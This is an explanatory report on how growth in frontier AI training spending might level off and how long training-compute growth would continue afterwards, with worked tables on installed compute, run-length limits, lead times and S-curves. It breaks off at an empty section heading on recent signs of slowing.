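# Gradual or abrupt: how growth in frontier AI training spending could slow, and when compute growth would follow

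## Where the growth in training compute comes from

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computer chips use for decimals. Most of the trend figures on this subject come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵. Its largest estimate for any training run is roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

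A frontier training run produces a model that is among the largest by training compute when it is released. Epoch AI counts the top ten models at any moment in some studies and the top five in others, but found similar growth with either cut-off. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold.

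Most of the growth in training compute comes from developers spending more on ever larger runs. Chips have also become cheaper for a given amount of computation. Spending on a training run cannot more than triple every year forever, and once it stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. How soon compute growth falls to that slower rate depends on whether spending growth slows gradually or stops abruptly.

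### Three measures of spending

"AI spending" can mean any of three sums, which differ greatly in size.

The *training budget* is the cost of the hardware time and energy that one frontier training run uses. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated it for 45 models. They depreciated the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking each year as newer hardware made the machines obsolete, counted only the value lost during each run, and added the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. The machines that trained it cost about $800 million to buy, but such machines can be used for other work after a run ends. A single estimate may be off by a factor of three or four, or five for models Google trained on its own TPU chips, but the growth rate across many models is more certain.

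The *compute bill* is what one developer pays in a year for all the computing it uses for training, experiments and serving users. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that OpenAI's 2024 bill was about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and nearly $2 billion for inference, the running of finished models for users. OpenAI rented its machines, so these sums are cloud rent and exclude construction costs. The training runs that produced released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

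*Capital spending*, or capex, is what the owners of data centres pay in a year for chips, buildings and power equipment. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies like these. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers' AI capex was expected to be nearly $700 billion that year, some of it for leases and power contracts that will provide computing only later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that total AI capex, including that of other owners, is approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year.

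Most of that trillion pays for things other than training. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI. The leading developers also use most of their own compute for experiments and for serving users. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it divided that spending as it did in 2024, about $3.5 billion would go to final training runs, or roughly a third of one per cent of a year's capex. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure is a year's rent while capex buys machines that last for several years, and because other developers also pay for frontier runs. But even several times OpenAI's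 sum would be a small part of the total.

The measures also grow at different rates. In the table, the growth rate for budgets comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, the rates for compute bills from its *Data Insights* of November 2026, and the rate for capex from its figures on the hyperscalers.

| Measure | Who pays, and for what | Example | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | A developer, for one frontier training run | GPT-4: about $40 million | 3.5x |
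| Compute bill | A developer, for a year of all its computing | OpenAI in 2026: about $50 billion | 3x at OpenAI, 4x at Anthropic |
| Capital spending | Owners of data centres, for a year of building and equipment | All AI capex in 2026: near $1 trillion | About 1.7x among hyperscalers |

The 1.7x is the growth of capex, and mistaking it for the growth of training budgets would suggest that training had already slowed sharply. Budgets can outgrow capex for some years because the leading developers are taking a rising share of the world's chips, and for the same reason they could keep growing for a while after capex went flat. Training growth can also slow while capex keeps rising. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI pointed out that the growth of training runs had slowed while data centre construction continued.

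### Budgets multiplied by price-performance

The number of FLOP in a training run equals its budget in dollars times the FLOP each dollar buys. FLOP per dollar is a form of price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

Denain and Wu use a formula for pricing training runs that, turned round, gives the parts of this quantity. A chip has a peak speed, a real training run reaches only a fraction of that peak, and an hour on the chip has a price. So:

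FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600 ÷ price of a chip-hour

Their standard chip is Nvidia's H800, with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chip runs at a quarter of its peak and costs $2 an hour, both within the ranges they allow, a dollar buys about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP. A training run of GPT-4's size would then cost about $45 million.

Since the multiplication holds in every year, it holds for growth from one year to the next:

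growth in training compute = growth in training budget × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's current trends show training budgets growing 3.5x a year and the amount of computing a dollar buys growing 1.49x a year. At those rates, a developer that raises its training budget from $100 million to $350 million over a year can do a run 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times as large, close to the 5x annual growth that Epoch AI reports for compute itself. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and hardware for one quarter.

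The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the spending and compute estimates share much of their data. Analysts calculate most training budgets from a run's hardware and running time, which also go into many estimates of its compute. The price-performance trend also covers different years from the compute trend, starting in 2023 rather than 2020. Capex allows a somewhat more independent test, because it comes from company accounts. Hyperscalers' capex has grown about 1.7x a year, and multiplying that by the 1.49x annual improvement in price-performance gives 2.5x. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown 2.5x a year since 2024.

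Compute growth can also be split into physical factors. In an analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. The first two multiply to about 2.6x as many chip-hours each year, and developers pay for chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues priced training runs at cloud rental rates and found that cost also grew 2.6x a year, as one would expect if an hour on an up-to-date chip costs about the same from year to year while the chip gets faster.

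Cottier and colleagues' preferred method, with hardware written down over time, gave spending growth of 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. This is well below the current 3.5x and fits the identity less well. Multiplied by the 1.38x they assumed for price-performance, it implies compute growth of 3.3x a year, whereas Epoch AI measured about 4.2x for frontier models after 2018. A likely reason is that the 1.38x covers only 32-bit arithmetic. Chip designers also gained a lot of speed by switching to shorter, less precise numbers, and Cottier and colleagues noted that counting those gains would raise the 1.38x.

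It is less clear whether budgets have grown 3.5x a year since GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on record by then cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is only about 2x a year over a little more than three years. But Epoch AI acknowledges that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025, so the costliest recent runs may be missing. The available estimates do not show whether budget growth has already slowed or the public data have fallen behind.

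### The residual growth rate

If training budgets stay flat, compute grows only at the rate that price-performance improves, called the residual growth rate. Compute growth does not drop to this rate at once, because chips from earlier years stay in service and new data centres take time to build. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months at 5x a year, but almost seven years at the residual rate of 1.4x a year.

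For some time, the usual estimate of annual growth in hardware performance per dollar was 1.3x to 1.4x. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) gave the upper end, with a median estimate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38x. Cottier and colleagues used this rate to write down the value of hardware. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the lower end. For estimates of this kind, Epoch AI divided the release price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, corrected for inflation and compared successive generations of leading chips.

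Epoch AI has since used a newer method to estimate that price-performance grows 1.49x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. This method measures the computing power that the average dollar buys, instead of tracking the leading chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold, across 24 kinds of chip, by what buyers spent on them.

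Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's sales data show fairly clearly that the gains came mainly from this switch, since a chip's price changes slowly once it is on the market. The H100, the main chip of the previous generation, gained about a quarter in performance per dollar over three years, and part of that was inflation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to a fifth in the fourth and almost four fifths by the end of 2025.

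If spending were flat, training compute would therefore grow in steps. A developer that held its training budget at $1 billion might increase the compute of its runs by 6% in a year without a new generation of chips, then double it in a year when it switched to one. Compute would grow 2.1x over the two years, so a steady rate of 1.4x a year, which gives 2.0x, describes the whole cycle well. It can be far off in a single year, and someone who saw training compute double in the second year could easily believe that budgets were still rising.

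The 1.49x figure warrants some caution. It rests on three years of data that include one big change of chip generation, and comparing the first and last quarters, instead of fitting a trend line, gives only about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads do not reach, and purchase prices, which differ from what developers pay to rent chips. Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 tight supply had raised the price of a chip-hour by about 30% that year, so a dollar of rent bought nearly a quarter less computing on the same chip.

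The worked examples below use 1.4x, which is at the top of the older range and inside the newer interval. At that rate compute doubles about every two years, compared with 2.6 years at 1.3x and 1.7 years at 1.49x.

Spending could stop growing in three ways. On an S-curve, growth slows smoothly as spending nears a ceiling, the highest yearly amount that revenue and investors will support. With a kink, spending grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling, then stays flat. In a correction, investors and lenders withdraw financing and spending falls below its earlier peak, though it may later recover.

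## Why compute growth slows later than spending

When compute growth falls to the residual rate depends on which kind of spending stops growing. If training budgets went flat at the start of 2028, the compute in a frontier run would grow about 1.4x that year. If capital spending went flat on the same date, the world's installed compute would keep growing faster than 1.4x a year until 2032.

Compute growth slows later than capex because each year's purchases add to the chips already in service. After several years of rapid growth, the older chips provide little compute compared with the newest ones, so buying the same amount again still increases the total a great deal.

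### Adding up the purchases

Suppose spending on chips grows 3.5x a year, a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year, and owners retire chips after five years. Purchases of computing then grow 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9x a year. If owners bought 1 unit of computing in the last year of growth, they bought 1 ÷ 4.9 = 0.204 units the year before, and 0.042, 0.008 and 0.002 units in the three years before that. Installed compute is the sum of the five, 1.256 units, and the newest chips supply about four fifths of it.

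Now spending goes flat. In year 1, the same money buys 1.4 units because hardware has become cheaper, and owners retire the oldest chips, which total 0.002 units. Installed compute rises to 2.654 units, 2.1 times the previous total. The table continues the calculation for later years.

| Year | Computing bought in the last five years, newest first | Installed compute | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (last year of growth) | 1 + 0.204 + 0.042 + 0.008 + 0.002 | 1.256 | 4.9x |
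| 1 | 1.4 + 1 + 0.204 + 0.042 + 0.008 | 2.654 | 2.1x |
| 2 | 1.96 + 1.4 + 1 + 0.204 + 0.042 | 4.606 | 1.7x |
| 3 | 2.744 + 1.96 + 1.4 + 1 + 0.204 | 7.308 | 1.6x |
| 4 | 3.842 + 2.744 + 1.96 + 1.4 + 1 | 10.946 | 1.5x |
| 5 | 5.378 + 3.842 + 2.744 + 1.96 + 1.4 | 15.324 | 1.4x |

By year 5, every chip in service was bought after spending stopped growing, so the whole stock grows at the same rate as each year's purchases. Installed compute is then 12 times as large as when spending stopped growing, whereas five years of growth at 1.4x a year would have multiplied it by only 5.4. The slowdown is still abrupt at first, with two thirds of the fall in annual growth from 4.9x to 1.4x, measured on a logarithmic scale, coming in the first year.

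The assumed five-year chip life mainly affects growth after the second year. If chips lasted three years instead, growth in the first two years would still be about 2.1x and 1.7x, but it would fall to 1.4x in the third year rather than the fifth. Five years is also the length of the leases Anthropic has signed for chips in its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

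How fast spending grew before the stop matters more. The example uses 3.5x, the growth rate of training budgets, which suits a developer whose purchases have grown that fast. Hyperscalers' capex has grown only about 1.7x a year, which leaves a larger stock of older chips relative to new purchases. Starting from 1.7x, the same calculation gives annual growth of 1.8x, 1.6x, 1.5x, 1.5x and 1.4x, or a ninefold increase over the five years. This second calculation is more realistic for the world's chips as a whole.

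Growth in chip purchases has already slowed once, which allows a rough test of the model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew at roughly 6x a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and has grown at about 2.5x a year since. Given those rates, the model predicts that installed compute would grow 3.1x in 2024, 2.7x in 2025 and 2.6x in 2026. Epoch AI puts the actual growth in 2025 at about threefold, and its *AI scaling* page lists a November 2026 finding of 2.6x over a year. The fit is good for such a crude model, but the inputs and the results are both based on chip sales, so the test mainly confirms that installed compute lags behind purchases as the model predicts.

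Training budgets can keep growing after capex goes flat. If a training run uses the same share of installed compute every year, it has 2.1 times as much compute in year 1 of the table as the year before. Each unit of compute costs 1.4 times less, so the run's budget rises by half. Over five years the budget would more than double. Developers and other tenants would have to fund the increase, even though data centre owners had stopped raising their own spending.

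A flat compute bill would slow compute growth much more sharply, because rent covers all the machines a developer uses, not only the latest additions. If a developer could rent everything afresh each year at current prices, its compute would grow 1.4x a year. But OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Under five-year contracts at fixed prices, a developer with a flat bill could replace only the contracts that expired. After years of 3.5x annual growth, those expiring contracts would make up less than one per cent of the bill, so the developer's compute would hardly grow at first.

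### Deliveries and signed contracts

The table treats chips as working from the year their owners buy them, but some months pass between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI assumes a gap of one and a half to six months, with a middle estimate of three. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. However, Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before they reach a company like CoreWeave.

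When purchases are growing fast, even a short gap between a chip's sale and its use means that a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million would have been running if the gap was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. This delay postpones the slowdown but doesn't make it more gradual. If chip purchases went flat in January, working compute would start to grow more slowly between spring and summer.

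Buildings and power equipment add a longer delay. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically takes one to two years to build, and larger ones take longer. Some of this year's capex therefore pays for sites that will receive their chips next year or later. If an owner's capex stopped growing, it could stop starting new sites and spend more on chips for those already under way. Its chip purchases would then keep rising for a time after its capex had levelled off. The table does not include this effect.

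Developers' contracts with data centre owners extend even further into the future. Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of computing contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Forlini reports that it also lists $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. After further deals and leases, the company's commitments reached about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was then spending almost $40 billion a year on compute, so the commitments equal more than 20 years of spending at that rate. If Anthropic decided in 2027 to sign no more contracts, a good deal of new compute would still be due to arrive.

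Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of the money under these contracts however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted customer business still to deliver. Anthropic can also leave some of its own contracts early. The investor site inter.capital notes that its contract with SpaceX, for $15 billion of compute a year until May 2029, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice. Signed contracts make it likely that compute keeps growing after a pause in new deals, as long as the developer can pay.

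Contract length also affects how much compute a company gets for its money. About $5 billion of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half the total, came from short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying these cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. Anthropic could replace them as cheaper long-term capacity comes into service. For a year or so, its compute might then grow faster than price-performance improves, even if its spending stayed flat.

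### The share of compute that goes to training

A developer can also make its training runs larger by moving compute from other work. In 2024, OpenAI spent 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, or about 7% of its total compute spending, on final training runs. In principle, it could have doubled the size of those runs without renting more chips.

The split between R&D and serving users differs between companies and changes from year to year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, a smaller share for R&D than in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, and Epoch AI puts R&D's share at 60%. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows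 most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far smaller revenues, put about 80% and 95% of their compute into R&D, respectively.

Epoch AI expects that frontier developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even as longer lead times slowed the total's growth. We can check that estimate against the table of purchases. If a developer's total compute follows the table after spending goes flat, it grows 2.1x in year 1. To keep its training runs growing 4.9x a year, the developer must then raise the share for final runs from 7% to 16%. In year 2 the share must reach 46%, and in year 3 it would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible.

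Two years is probably an overestimate. If the developer still used half its compute to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, a share of 46% for final runs would leave 4% for experiments. Developers use experiments to decide what to put into a large run, so cutting them to almost nothing would make the large run a worse investment. A developer could more plausibly raise the share to 16%, the first step, and complete part of the second.

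Demand from users also limits the share. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a rough estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, is growing about 10x a year, while the number the world's chips can serve is growing 3–4x. When customers are waiting for capacity, each chip moved to training costs the developer revenue. In a financial crisis, developers might move compute from training to paying users.

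A developer that uses this buffer will see a sharper slowdown when it runs out. With a constant share for training, runs in the example would grow 2.1x, 1.7x and 1.6x in the first three years of flat spending. With a share that rises to 46%, they would grow 4.9x, 4.9x and 1.6x. An outside observer would see growth stay on the old trend for two years after spending stopped growing, then drop suddenly.

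The leading developers can draw on a similar reserve outside their own companies, since they still use less than half of the world's AI compute. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world total and grow their compute 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. They would exhaust this reserve much sooner if capex stayed flat. If the world total grew 1.8x in the first year and 1.6x in the second, as in the milder version of the model, the two companies would need 44% of all AI compute after one year of 4x growth and more than 100% after two.

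### How long a training run can usefully last

The factors so far let compute growth outlast spending growth, but a limit on the length of training runs could slow the growth of training compute while capex is still rising. Developers have made runs larger partly by making them longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. This is slightly below the 1.53x from its separate breakdown of training compute into physical factors.

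Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. A developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline, and must choose when to buy chips and begin. The compute it gets per dollar is the price-performance of the chips on the starting date multiplied by the time left until the deadline. If price-performance improves at a continuous rate g, a short delay d raises the first factor by a fraction g × d. For a run of length L, the same delay cuts the second by a fraction d ÷ L. The gain and the loss balance when g = 1 ÷ L, so the best length is:

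L = 1 ÷ g

Any run longer than this limit would have achieved more by starting later. Algorithmic progress strengthens the case for waiting, since each unit of compute then achieves more, and its rate adds to g. Growing budgets can have the same effect, because a developer that waits can start with more money. The limit therefore depends heavily on which of these trends g includes. The table shows the limit under Sevilla and colleagues' growth rates.

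| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate a year (g) | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | no simple formula | 10.2 months |

The last row, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, covers a developer that can add new chips to a training run already under way. This developer does not need to wait for a bigger budget before starting the run, because it can spend the money when it arrives. It still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, since it may be unable to change its training method once the run starts.

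The figure of about nine months comes from an update in which Epoch AI counted improvements in hardware and algorithms but left out growing budgets, reasoning that engineers can add chips during a run. It assumed that each year price-performance improves 1.35x and the compute needed for a given result falls threefold. As continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10 a year. They add up to 1.40, and 1 ÷ 1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Together they improve what a developer can achieve by about 12% a month. If a developer planning a 12-month run started a month late and kept the same end date, it would lose a twelfth of its training time but still come out about 3% ahead. With a four-month run, the same delay would leave it about 16% behind.

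Epoch AI's central estimate is that frontier training runs will reach the limit on their length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide partly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 2x to 6x a year, and at 2x the limit would be about a year. If scarcer compute slowed the experiments that lead to better algorithms, longer runs would become worthwhile again, and developers would regain a little of the lost growth in compute.

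The argument does not apply to developers that rent a small part of a large cloud. Sevilla and colleagues note that these developers do best to wait and then train briefly on many chips. Frontier developers cannot do this because they rent on a scale that no cloud company can supply at short notice. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. Breakdowns and uncertainty about future hardware also favour shorter runs, so the real limit may be less than nine months.

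Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5x if nothing else changed. Growth in training budgets would also slow, from 3.5x to 2.5x a year, because the chip-hours in a run would increase only with the number of chips. Both slowdowns could happen without a shortage of money, since capex could keep rising at its old rate while the additional chips went to experiments, users or more separate runs.

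To stay on the 5x trend, developers would have to put more chips into each run. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 3.3x a year. If each year's run filled the largest site and lasted 1.4 times as long as the previous year's, the compute used per run would grow 4.6x a year, close to the trend, but it would grow only 3.3x if run length stayed constant. To make up the difference, developers would have to spread each run across several sites whose combined capacity grew about 5x a year.

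## A smooth levelling-off: the S-curve

On an S-curve, spending growth declines over several years, without a single date on which it stops. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

S(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

S(t) is yearly spending at time t, and the curve has three parameters. K is the ceiling, and m is the midpoint, the date on which spending reaches half the ceiling. The third parameter, r, is the continuous rate at which spending grows while it is still tiny compared with the ceiling. For growth of 3.5x a year, r is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. As spending rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling:

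growth rate = r × (1 − S ÷ K)

When spending reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it still grows at 90% of its initial exponential rate. At half the ceiling, it grows at half the initial rate, so growth that began at 3.5x a year has slowed to 1.9x a year.

The easiest way to follow the curve year by year is to divide spending by the room left below the ceiling, because this ratio rises by the same factor every year (here 3.5). Suppose training budgets have a ceiling of $10 billion and now stand at $200 million. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 9.8 = 0.0204. A year later it is 0.0204 × 3.5 = 0.0714, which means a budget of about $670 million.

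| Year | Training budget | Share of ceiling | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 billion | 2% | |
| 1 | $0.67 billion | 7% | 3.3x |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | 20% | 3.0x |
| 3 | $4.7 billion | 47% | 2.3x |
| 4 | $7.5 billion | 75% | 1.6x |
| 5 | $9.1 billion | 91% | 1.2x |
| 6 | $9.7 billion | 97% | 1.1x |

Growth in the first two years is so close to 3.5x that an observer could easily miss the slowdown, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate in advance.

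The faster spending grows at first, the shorter the slowdown. Spending takes 4.4 ÷ r years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, where r is the natural log of the initial annual growth factor. That is 3.5 years if spending initially grows 3.5x a year, as training budgets do, but 8.3 years if it grows 1.7x a year, as hyperscalers' capex does.

### The argument from lead times

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI gave reasons to expect a gradual slowdown. Their first premise is that nobody knows how much a far larger investment in compute would earn. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors who overestimated the returns could lose most of it. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and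 chipmakers reacted with disbelief. In an economic model called GATE, the best amount to invest in AI today is $25 trillion. Edelman and Ho doubt that result and note that the model largely leaves out delays in building.

From this they infer that investors will expand in steps of perhaps 10x, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. Their other main premise is that bigger steps take longer, because each new scale requires something slower to build. They estimated the lead time at each level of investment.

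| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

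The last step is so slow because existing factories could not meet the demand. An investment of $300 billion might buy tens or hundreds of millions of AI chips, while the chipmaker TSMC produced one to two million H100s in 2024. American chip factories took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and permits could add several more years.

Together, the estimates imply that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of lead time. Investors therefore wait longer and longer to see their returns, and growth slows. Edelman and Ho illustrated this with OpenAI, which by their estimate had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay this by some five years, to about 2035.

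A simple calculation gives about the same delay. When OpenAI's stock of compute is worth $15 billion, it takes one year to grow 2.2x. If each tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to that time, growing 2.2x takes two years at $150 billion and 2.8 years at $1 trillion, so annual growth falls from 2.2x to 1.5x and then to 1.3x. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about ten years, compared with a little over five at a steady 2.2x.

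This calculation has no ceiling, so growth keeps slowing but never stops. Lead times can explain why spending growth would slow gradually, but spending would level off only if something else limited it, such as the revenue that AI can earn.

### How well the premises hold

Builders can sometimes shorten lead times a great deal. xAI built Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could pay to speed up construction, and AI and robots might eventually do some of the design and building. Edelman and Ho accept all this but don't expect it to save enough time to prevent a slowdown. They also admit there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

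They are less sure about the size of the effect. Their main estimate is a year of extra lead time per tenfold increase, but near the end of the essay they treat eight months as the standard figure and consider four months plausible. In the calculation above, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about three years, and four months by a little over a year and a half.

Building times have since lengthened. In July 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that a data centre took three years to build, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*. But OpenAI's spending has not slowed. The 2.2x growth in the example was the rise in its compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. From 2025 to 2026 its compute spending roughly tripled, to about $50 billion. This is weak evidence against the argument, because it covers only one year and capacity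 that opened in 2026 often depended on decisions made a year or two earlier.

The premise that investors wait for results looks weaker. Edelman and Ho themselves suggest that better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, might let investors judge returns before a model is in use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a case in which lenders did not wait. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centres and hardware, although its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders then committed nearly $50 billion to the project, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

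About $35 billion of this debt pays for Google's TPU chips, and the lenders release it in roughly 16 stages over a little more than a year. Each payment depends on the arrival of more machines, which serve as collateral, and not on what Anthropic earns from the previous ones, so the stages differ from the cautious steps that Edelman and Ho describe. The lenders protected themselves with guarantees and higher interest instead. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt, most of it at 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. So for a project costing tens of billions of dollars, uncertainty about returns made some of the money more expensive but did not delay it. It is unknown whether lenders would do the same for a trillion-dollar project.

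### An S-curve in capacity

People also use "S-curve" for the growth of installed capacity, the total power of the data centres in service, measured in gigawatts (GW). Spending that follows an S-curve rises to the ceiling and stays there, but if capacity follows one, yearly investment rises and then falls, because owners who have finished expanding only need to replace old equipment.

Suppose that capacity initially grows 3x a year, that it will level off at 100 GW, and that owners replace a fifth of it every year. For growth of 3x a year, r is 1.10. Investment, measured in gigawatts of equipment bought per year, is the sum of expansion and replacement:

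investment = 1.10 × capacity × (1 − capacity ÷ 100) + 0.2 × capacity

The table gives the yearly pace of each part at successive dates.

| Years from midpoint | Capacity (GW) | Expansion (GW a year) | Replacement (GW a year) | Investment (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| −1 | 25 | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| 0 | 50 | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| 1 | 75 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
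| 3 | 96 | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| 4 | 99 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Investment peaks at 38 GW a year, or 38% of final capacity, about four months after the midpoint. It then falls by about half, to 20 GW a year, or 20%, with most of the drop coming within three years. This happens without a panic among lenders or any fall in capacity. At $38 billion per gigawatt, yearly spending would drop from about $1.5 trillion to $760 billion. It would probably drop further, because buildings outlast chips and owners would not have to replace everything.

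How far investment would fall depends on how fast capacity grew at the start. With initial growth of 1.7x a year, investment would peak at 25 GW and fall by only a fifth. With initial growth below about 1.2x, it would not fall, because replacement would increase as fast as expansion declined.

If spending followed the S-curve instead, and levelled off at the same 38 GW a year, capacity would keep rising until it reached 190 GW, when replacing a fifth of it each year would use up all 38 GW. Two forecasters could therefore agree that AI is on an S-curve, and on how high investment will go, but disagree by a factor of nearly two about final capacity and later spending.

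In October 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that cloud companies would add 32 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, 48% more than in 2026, and 39 GW in 2028, 21% more than in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its final level, so if capacity is following one and these forecasts are right, it will not reach the halfway point before 2028.

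Compute would keep growing even if data centre power levelled off, because new chips do more calculation with the same power. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year.

### Signs of slowing so far

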